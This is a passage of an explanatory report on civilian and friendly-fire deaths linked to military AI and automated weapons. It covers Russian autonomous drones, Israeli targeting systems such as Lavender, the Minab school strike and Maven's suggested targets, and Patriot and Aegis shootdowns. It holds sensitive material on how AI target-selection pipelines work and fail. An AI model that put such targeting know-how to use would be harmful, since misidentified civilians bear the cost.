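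Some of the coverage lost this distinction. People selected the petrol station, and the drone struck a wall, but the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database with AI-written summaries, describes the drone as independently selecting and striking the station. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion piece in The Moscow Times, also describes the drone as determining targets on its own. Simplified accounts like these make it easier for the public to blame AI for the deaths, but sceptics can easily point out their errors.

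### Which case came first?

Both events have been announced as the first of their kind. New Scientist reported in a headline that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) went further and called the 2024 test the first confirmed case of AI systems killing people in combat. The case was not confirmed, because the claim still rested on Kokhanovskyy's account. In August the same OECD database called the Zaporizhzhia event "one of the first confirmed cases" of lethal force by AI without human oversight.

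Dubow attributes the first "killer AI drone" to Russia, which can be correct only if the Ukrainian test did not happen or does not count. Other writers made narrower claims that are consistent with the Ukrainian test. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called Zaporizhzhia the first documented instance in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, meaning without a person making the final decision to attack. Bondar's claim is the safest because it covers only documented cases of Russian drones killing civilians.

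Autonomous drones could have killed people before the first documented cases without anyone finding out. Russia had tested drones that pick their own targets before July 2026, and The Insider notes only that nobody had reported deaths from them. When a drone kills a soldier in a trench, investigators rarely collect the pieces and read the code. They could in Zaporizhzhia because Ukraine held the city and some of the drones had failed to explode. Any evidence from the 2024 test would have been on or behind the Russian lines. The known cases are therefore the ones that left evidence where investigators could reach it, and the first autonomous killing of the war may never be identified.

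Which case came first also depends on what "first" means. Even excluding land mines, the claim about Libya is older than both Ukrainian cases, though it never included a confirmed death. "First" can mean the first weapon to find its own target, the first to do so with machine learning, or the first that investigators could examine afterwards. There are good grounds for calling the Zaporizhzhia case first only in the last sense, and only among drones with this type of software.

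### Kyiv in December 2026

The next deaths that Ukrainians linked to autonomy came in much larger attacks. On the afternoon of 2 December, Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones at Kyiv and its suburbs, damaging four apartment buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy. Heins (2026), in *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old*, put the toll that evening at 10 dead and 59 injured. The next day, a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in the residential district of Obolon, killing at least four people. Another hit an apartment block on the edge of the city and killed one person.

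In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser on military technology, blames the scattered pattern of the 2 December attack on how the drones behave under jamming. He says two jamming systems protect Kyiv. One stops Shaheds from using GPS to reach their targets, and the other cuts the radio link to those under direct control. Jamming cannot bring a Shahed down or send it somewhere harmless, so the drones relied on their own guidance and hit the city more or less "anywhere".

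This could describe two different things. According to Beskrestnov, a Shahed that loses its remote guidance normally keeps searching for a target until it runs out of fuel. A drone that does this and then attacks something it recognises is an autonomous weapon. But he also said that the Russians had used a different program on 2 December. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, includes his explanation that under this alternative the drone strikes wherever it happens to be. Such a drone does not select a target, so the people it kills are victims of indiscriminate bombardment more than of AI.

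The Financial Times reported that Russia increasingly attacks Kyiv with drones that use AI to detect targets, and that analysts and officials fear a jammed drone could attack any building in the city. But the same report contains evidence for a simpler explanation of the damage in the centre, which is that Russia was aiming at that part of the city. If so, the drones that came down beside the opera house and the embassy were not far off course. Rob Lee, a military analyst at the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, said that Russia had rarely struck the government and diplomatic quarter by day before September, and that the recent attacks showed a greater willingness to take risks. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the Ukrainian president's office, accused Russia of openly targeting embassies.

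Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using Kyiv as a test range. By his count, Russia launched roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight within 48 hours. He argues that Russia is calibrating camera-based AI guidance and checking the results in videos that residents post online. This would help explain the timing, since such drones are more effective at night but cameras work better by day. Luzghin acknowledges that Russia could also have chosen daytime simply to frighten people, and he describes the technology only as terminal guidance.

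Beskrestnov's evidence was the pattern of the strikes, which he said anyone could see from the day's events. Code from a drone that came down in Kyiv would be much better evidence, because it could show whether the drone was trained to recognise certain buildings or vehicles, or programmed to dive once it lost its signals.

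## What part did AI play in choosing targets in Gaza?

The Israeli systems at issue in Gaza are targeting decision support, software that proposes targets for officers to approve. If the reporting on them is right, they contributed to far more deaths than the autonomous drones in Libya and Ukraine did. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that one system listed up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military denies that it has an AI system that identifies militants. Even by the officers' account, people decided who counted as a target and how many civilians the army could kill along with each one, so it is disputed how much of the killing was due to the software. Fortune (2024) pointed out that coverage of AI in warfare had mostly focused on Terminator-style weapons, which these systems do not resemble.

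### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is an AI system that proposes buildings as targets. The Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, wrote about it in November 2023. According to an extract in Longreads (2023), it can generate targets almost automatically and much faster than the army could before. The extract also quotes a former intelligence officer who compared the result to a "mass assassination factory". The system's existence is not in dispute, because the Israeli military had described it in its own publications.

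Lavender is an AI system that proposes people as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* revealed it in April 2024. According to the magazine's sources, the system gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learns what known militants have in common and looks for the same features in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of the features a similar machine could use: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

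"Where's Daddy?" tracks people already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family's home. Officers copied names into it from Lavender's lists. The Gospel was a separate system for identifying buildings as targets.

AI targeting in Gaza depends on mass surveillance, which can mislead. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using there relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. One reason, according to a +972 source, is that people in a war lose their phones or give them to relatives, so the army cannot be sure whose phone it is tracking.

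### One name, from data to strike

A hypothetical man in Gaza works for the civil defence, which puts out fires and digs people out of rubble. He has never fought, but he often phones police officers and officials of the Hamas government. If +972's sources are right, his name could have gone through these steps in the first weeks of the war:

1. People decide who counts as a target. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army allowed the bombing of any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. It had previously reserved this for senior commanders.
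2. People choose the training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers.
3. The software scores the man. His calls resemble those of the people in the training data, and he gets, for instance, 78.
4. People set the score that makes someone a target. On Monday it is 80 and he is safe. On Tuesday the army runs short of targets and lowers it to 75, which puts him on the list.
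5. An officer checks the name by listening for a male voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake. The man passes.
6. An officer decides to enter him in the tracking system. One source said that he once added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.
7. The software reports that the man is at home, and an officer marks the house for bombing.
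8. Software estimates how many civilians are inside. An officer compares the estimate with the limit that the army has set, and the army chooses a bomb. For junior militants it was usually an unguided one, because guided bombs were expensive and scarce.
9. The air force bombs the house, usually at night. Sometimes the target has left by then, because nobody checked again.

People make decisions at almost every step, but most of those decisions are about whole categories of people. After the scoring, the voice check is the only time anyone examines whether this man belongs on the list, and it cannot show that he is a rescue worker.

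### The figures and Israel's reply

+972 Magazine's figures come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to generate targets.

| What the figure measures | Reported figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People listed | Up to 37,000 | Four of the six officers; a senior officer, B., called it the peak |
| Names wrongly listed | About 10% | The army's own check of several hundred names, as the officers described it |
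| Time to check a name | About 20 seconds | B., on his own practice |
| Civilians the army would accept killing per junior militant | Up to 15 or 20 | Officers differ; B. said the limit fell to five after a week, then rose again |
| Civilians the army would accept killing per senior commander | More than 100, on several occasions | Two officers |

At 20 seconds a name, a dozen officers could get through the whole list in two or three working days. The casualty limits were also far above American ones. Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run the air war against the Islamic State group, said in 2021 that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero civilian deaths, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

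Several of the officers described their own part in the killing, and one reported authorising the bombing of hundreds of private homes. People rarely invent such things about themselves, which makes the account more credible. But the officers disagree about timing. The army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without further checks about two weeks into the war. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, so it would have been nearly over when the army gave that permission. Another said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking system a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, the period in which officers trusted Lavender without further checks may have been much less deadly than the article suggests.

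The Israeli military denies using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one, in a statement The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It says Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the army may attack. It says analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike. The military also says that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and it rejects any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

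The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. In footage and slides obtained by +972, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold, which is prediction in the ordinary sense of the word. He said the army had used it in 2021. He also stressed that people take the final decisions, which agrees with the official reply. The claim about independent checks is harder to judge, because the military cited its directives, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the directives.

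### What a 10% error rate means

An error rate of ten per cent among the 37,000 people listed would mean that 3,700 were listed wrongly. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so Lavender could make that many mistakes while wrongly flagging only about one in 600 of those who were not militants.

Even as an estimate of wrong listings, 3,700 is rough. If the army's sample contained 400 names, chance alone would allow a true error rate from about 7% to 13%, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. The error rate would also change with the threshold, because a lower one brings in people who look less like militants. If the list had 20,000 names with 10% wrong, and a lower threshold added 17,000 names with 30% wrong, the total would be 7,100 mistakes, almost twice the 3,700 estimate.

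The 10% figure also depends on what the army counted as a mistake. +972 writes in one place that the army checked whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, and in another that it checked whether they belonged to Hamas's military wing. A Hamas policeman might pass the first test and fail the second. If the army used the looser test, more than 10% of the people on the list were civilians.

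None of this gives a count of wrongful deaths. The army did not bomb everyone on the list. One officer recalled that if an attack fell through, another 36,000 targets were waiting. So some people whom Lavender wrongly listed were never attacked, and others may have survived an attack. But the figure also leaves out people who died because the system followed the wrong phone. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else. Checking whether the listed name belonged to a militant might not catch this, because the name could be right.

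Most importantly, the error rate leaves out the other people in the house. A strike on a correctly identified militant could kill his whole family without raising the error rate. According to UN figures cited by +972, more than half of the people killed in the first month of the war, 6,120 in all, belonged to 1,340 families.

### Commercial cloud and AI services

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than just before the October 2023 attack. The military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, and could then cross-check the results with its own targeting systems.

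In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Journalists had reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and the company said its own review supported parts of that account. This does not show that a commercial AI model proposed anyone as a target. But a wrong transcript or translation could make an innocent call look suspicious, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name would not find the mistake.

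### The school in Minab

AI-assisted targeting has also been credibly linked to civilian deaths from a US strike in Iran, though the evidence for AI's role is weaker than for the strike itself. The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign. A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles and 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are somewhat higher. Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026) reported the mission's finding that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes. The investigators said US forces had acted recklessly before this strike and another on a sports centre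 in Lamerd, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

There is also good evidence of how the school became a target. The building stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall appears between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a US military investigation's preliminary findings that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

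According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had flagged the change in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. CNN's sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

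*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts that American officials told reporters the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System in the campaign against Iran. Maven is a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources, and the officials said it identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "target identification", among other tasks. These reports concern the campaign as a whole and do not establish that Claude proposed the school as a target.

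People first speculated that AI was to blame for the choice of the school. In the spring, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that this was wrong. In October, Bloomberg gave a more complicated account, relayed by EconoTimes. People involved in the military's internal review said that the records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. They said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

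The two accounts are compatible. The error was in the data before Maven used it, and people had failed to correct it for years. Maven may have passed it on to officers who had little time to question it. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

The allegation about Maven still rests on unnamed people who described an unpublished review. In July the US government had not yet accepted blame directly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings.

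### Did software or policy cause the deaths?

Critics of the software argue that it sped up the killing and weakened the checks. In earlier wars, an Israeli officer who wanted to bomb a militant at home had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior member, find his address and establish when he was there. Officers could do this for a few dozen people but not for tens of thousands. The commander of Unit 8200 had described people as a "bottleneck" in his book two years before the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Automation bias would make this worse. B. said that officers checked Lavender's output at first, but stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time.

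Others blame human policy. The army decided to bomb junior militants at home, accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each and use unguided bombs, and no algorithm required any of this. According to +972's sources, it turned to Lavender because it had already expanded the list of people it was willing to kill. Some of the worst strikes had little to do with Lavender. To kill Ayman Nofal, a senior Hamas commander, the army reportedly authorised about 300 civilian deaths. B. recalled that the army destroyed four buildings when it knew the target was in one of them. A source in +972's first article said that "everything is intentional" and that when a small girl dies in her home, somebody in the army has decided that her death was acceptable.

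Suppose an army bombs 1,000 homes, each strike kills the target and five civilians, and 10% of the targets are not militants. It kills 5,100 civilians, including the 100 people wrongly targeted. With a perfect target list, it would have bombed 900 homes and still killed 4,500 civilians. A rule against bombing a home with anyone else inside would have prevented at least 5,000 of the deaths. In this example, the policy of bombing occupied homes matters far more than the software's mistakes. But if analysts working by hand could have found only 50 targets in the same time, about 250 civilians would have died. In Gaza, software mainly raised the number of strikes, and policy mainly set the number of deaths per strike. Total deaths are the product of the two, so the software made the policy deadlier and vice versa.

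Policy still seems to have come first in Gaza, since the army widened its definition of a target before it approved the unchecked use of Lavender. But the software also played a part, because the army knew it had a way to find tens of thousands of junior militants, and an order to kill them in their homes would have made little sense without one.

It is also unclear whether the army, without Lavender, would have gone back to slow, careful checks or bombed with less information. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

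The best evidence would be the Israeli army's own strike records. They could show whether Lavender or an analyst supplied a name, what score Lavender gave it, how long an officer spent reviewing it, the limit on civilian casualties that day, and who died. If strikes under the same limit killed similar numbers of civilians whether the name came from Lavender or an analyst, the limit probably mattered more than the source. A much higher rate of mistaken identity among Lavender's targets would be evidence that the software was at fault. The rate at which officers rejected names would show whether their checks had become a formality.

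Changes during the war could also help separate the effects of policy from those of the software. B. said that when the limit fell from 15 civilians to five, the army found it very difficult to attack, because it could not bomb a house with the whole family home. If civilian deaths fell sharply in that period while the software stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that policy was driving them. If strikes and mistakes rose when the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking them, while the casualty limit stayed the same, that would suggest the software was responsible. RUSI notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims unless Israel gives them access to its systems, which it has little reason to do.

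Comparisons from other wars are easier to get but less conclusive. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. This casts doubt on the claim that such tools make war more precise, but it does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed.

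Maven's logs and the Pentagon's review of the Minab strike could show whether Maven recommended the school, which data it used, and whether anyone opened the underlying file before approving the strike. American doctrine includes an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target, but it is not publicly known whether Central Command did this for the school. If it skipped the check because Maven had produced too many targets, the software's speed contributed to the deaths. If analysts did the check but relied on the same outdated record, the school would probably have been on the target list even without AI.

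## When have automated weapons killed the wrong people by mistake?

Four accidents often come up in debates about automated weapons, but automation clearly contributed to only one of them. In 2003 crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down a British and an American aircraft, partly because they trusted a computer that had classified the aircraft as missiles. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data from their computers and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. South African investigators blamed a mechanical failure for the deaths of nine soldiers at Lohatlha in 2007. The evidence suggests that a human pilot caused the loss of three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026.

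### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board, including 66 children. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. Aegis can fire automatically, but the captain, Will Rogers, himself decided to fire while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. He believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards his ship.

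The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner was climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending and gaining speed, and one had reported a military code. His equipment was probably still set to the range of Bandar Abbas airport, which Iran's air force also used, and may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the crew, under stress, had interpreted what they saw to fit the attack they expected.

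This is almost the opposite of automation bias, because a crew that believed the computer's altitude readings would have known that the aircraft was climbing. But the design of Aegis was also partly at fault. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he relied on other people to read it out from smaller screens, and they had to compare successive numbers to tell a climb from a descent.

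### How Patriot crews came to shoot down friendly aircraft

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where a computer classifies what the radar detects and recommends when to fire. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator. On 2 April, another US battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The military calls mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces fratricide.

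The Tornado's loss is the better documented, thanks to an RAF inquiry summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait in the middle of the night. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles mainly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world rather than the few that Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent, and the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

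A system called identification friend or foe (IFF) should have caught the mistake. The battery sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code. The Patriot crew got no answer to their encrypted signal, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. The allies also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's computer. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure would probably have kept the Tornado from sending either code.

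The crew had about a minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to spot false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and could not see the wider air traffic. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

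The army had taught the crew automation bias, which is usually described as a habit that people slip into. The inquiry also lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters. The crew, not the software, launched the missile.

The computer classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study which found that the human operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

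Missiles were also very rare compared with friendly aircraft, though the army had expected heavy missile attacks. According to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, the first 30 days brought nine ballistic missile attacks that the Patriot batteries might have had to counter, and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If a computer wrongly classified only one of those flights in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms that month, nearly a third of all its alarms. Crews who trusted alarms as much as they would under a heavy attack overestimated the chance that an alarm was real.

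John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's studies of the shootdowns, argued more generally in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017) that people are very bad at noticing when an automated system goes wrong. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better, then leave a person in place to catch the machine's mistakes. The better the machine usually performs, the less practice that person gets at overruling it.

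### Was automation to blame at Lohatlha and in Kuwait?

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatlha, a South African army training ground, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. The gun was an Oerlikon GDF-005, a twin-barrelled weapon that a radar and a computer can aim. Within days Wired ran the headline "Robot Cannon Kills 9, Wounds 14", and South African journalists asked whether software was responsible.

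In January 2008 the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, announced that the military's board of inquiry had blamed an undetected mechanical failure. No public evidence shows that a computer selected the soldiers as targets or aimed the gun at them. A gun that swings the wrong way and fires because a part has broken is dangerous with or without a computer, so the case belongs with industrial accidents, although writers on military robots kept citing it.

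On the third day of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), released on 2 March. All six crew members ejected and survived. Many people assumed that a Patriot was responsible, since Kuwait has them. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) called this the general consensus and connected the losses with a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over fully automated weapons.

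By then, The Wall Street Journal had already reported a better explanation. Three people familiar with the first reports said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) noted that Air & Space Forces Magazine had heard much the same. A video that emerged a few days later appears to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. Nobody has confirmed that it is authentic, but The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) judged it genuine and said the weapon was probably a Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile.

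A Sidewinder steers itself after launch, but the pilot has to press a trigger to fire it. A former F/A-18 pilot told The War Zone that someone might launch one by accident, but not three. He could not see how a pilot would misidentify an aircraft at close range, unless perhaps ground controllers had pointed the pilot to the wrong one and the pilot then saw what he expected to see. That would resemble the Vincennes shootdown more than the Patriot shootdowns.

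The United States and Kuwait do not appear to have published the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire and gives no explanation. Faulty identification equipment or a misleading display could have contributed, so it is too early to rule out software. But the available evidence does not suggest that an automated weapon chose the targets.

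### Why copies of one system fail together

The Patriot crews fired at one aircraft at a time, and Defense One (2015) points out that people with physical access to the system could then disable it to prevent more deaths. A malfunctioning weapon with no operator could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition.

Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that such weapons may fail less often than people and still be more dangerous when they do. How much damage a failing weapon can do depends on its firepower, range and speed, and on how long it takes somebody to correct it. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area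 for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find one. A reusable drone with several missiles and the same fault could hit many.

The damage also depends on how many copies of the weapon are in use. Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, and an enemy who learns to hack or trick one can do the same to the rest. A shared failure happens when one flaw makes many copies of a system fail in the same way at the same time. People differ more, and Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield would make precisely the same mistake in the same way.

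Suppose an army launches 500 drones at once, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per mission of mistakenly attacking friendly troops. That averages half an error per launch. If the errors are independent, about 61% of launches have none, and only about one in 6,000 has five or more. Now suppose instead that all the errors come from one shared flaw, which an unusual condition triggers once in 1,000 launches. The average is still half an error per launch, but when the flaw is triggered, all 500 drones attack friendly troops.

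| Source of the errors | Average errors per launch | Launches without errors | Launches with five or more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults in 500 drones | 0.5 | 61% | About 1 in 6,000 |
| One flaw that all 500 share | 0.5 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000, each with 500 errors |
| Five different programs with a separate flaw in each, 100 drones per program | 0.5 | 99.5% | About 1 in 200, nearly always with 100 errors |

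The shared flaw is also much harder to find in testing. With independent faults, ten trial launches would produce five errors on average, and the army would almost certainly notice. With the shared flaw, there is a 99% chance that ten trial launches produce no errors. Even after 1,000 launches, there is a 37% chance that the flaw has never appeared, so an army could have an excellent safety record until the disaster happens.

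The example is deliberately extreme. A real trigger, such as an unfamiliar uniform or a certain angle of sunlight, might affect only the drones that encountered it, and only those near friendly troops could hit them. An army could also launch the drones in waves and stop after the first error, if it noticed in time and could still contact them. Using several programs would make failures smaller but more frequent, as the table shows. This works only if the programs have different flaws, which is doubtful if their developers trained them on the same pictures.

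Militaries have already had shared failures, though not of this kind. Scharre cites eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when the jets crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the problem. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, discusses a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile in 1991. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's timekeeping error grew the longer its computer ran, and after more than 100 hours the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Any other Patriot with the same software would have developed the same error after as many hours.

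Better engineering makes such flaws rarer, but it is unlikely to remove them all. Scharre cites estimates that the most rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which at that rate would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody can test every combination of circumstances to find the harmful ones. Software that learns from examples can also make mistakes that look bizarre to people, and developers may not think to test for them.

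### Would people make fewer mistakes?

Friendly fire is common even without automation. New Lines Magazine cites some estimates that it accounts for up to a fifth of casualties in war. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people, even though they had looked at the helicopters first.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a friendly-fire incident in Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers and was twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos concedes that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. But he wants AI only to advise, because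 he thinks close ground combat requires judgement about people's intentions that computers lack.

Larry Lewis, whose 2019 study of the risks of military AI uses the F/A-18 shootdown as an example, suggests that uncrewed systems could wait or move closer to identify a target, since losing a machine is better than killing the wrong people. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired because they thought a missile was about to hit them, and waiting a little longer would probably have prevented the mistake. But an army benefits from this only if it is willing to lose the machine, which is easier with a cheap drone than with a Patriot radar.

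*AI and Autonomy in War*, from CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, argues that the problems people usually fear from autonomous weapons pose little real risk of fratricide or civilian deaths. It attributes these fears to critics misjudging the technology or forgetting that a weapon is only one part of a larger process for using force. The Patriot case partly supports this argument, since working IFF equipment or a better link to headquarters might have saved the Tornado. But it also weakens the argument, because several of those safeguards failed on the same night.

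Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons may make fewer mistakes than people. The disagreement is mostly about whether the average error rate is the right measure. If people attacked friendly troops in 2 out of every 1,000 missions, twice the drones' rate in the example above, then over 1,000 launches of 500 missions each, people would make about 1,000 errors and the drones about 500. An army that wanted to lose as few soldiers as possible over a long war should prefer the drones, even with the shared flaw, but one that could not withstand losing hundreds of soldiers in one afternoon might reasonably prefer the larger number of scattered errors.

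People's errors are not fully independent either, which narrows the gap. Patriot crews had the same training and were all told to trust the system, so a different crew might well have shot down the Tornado too. In Kuwait, if the reports are right, one pilot made the same mistake three times. But people do sometimes disagree. On the day of the Iran Air disaster, the captain of another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, tracked the same airliner and decided it was not a threat.

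Nobody appears to have good figures for comparing human and machine error under the same conditions. The comparison would require knowing how often each attacked the wrong target, how many chances each had to do so, and how often the errors came in groups. Militaries rarely publish even the number of attacks on wrong targets.

### What followed

The destruction of Flight 655 caused the most anger. Iran called it a deliberate crime and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. President Ronald Reagan expressed deep regret, and in a 1996 settlement the US government agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died. The navy later gave Rogers a medal for his time in command, which many Iranians took as an insult. It also paid for research on how people make decisions under stress. The navy drew lessons about crews and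 their displays but did not restrict automation.

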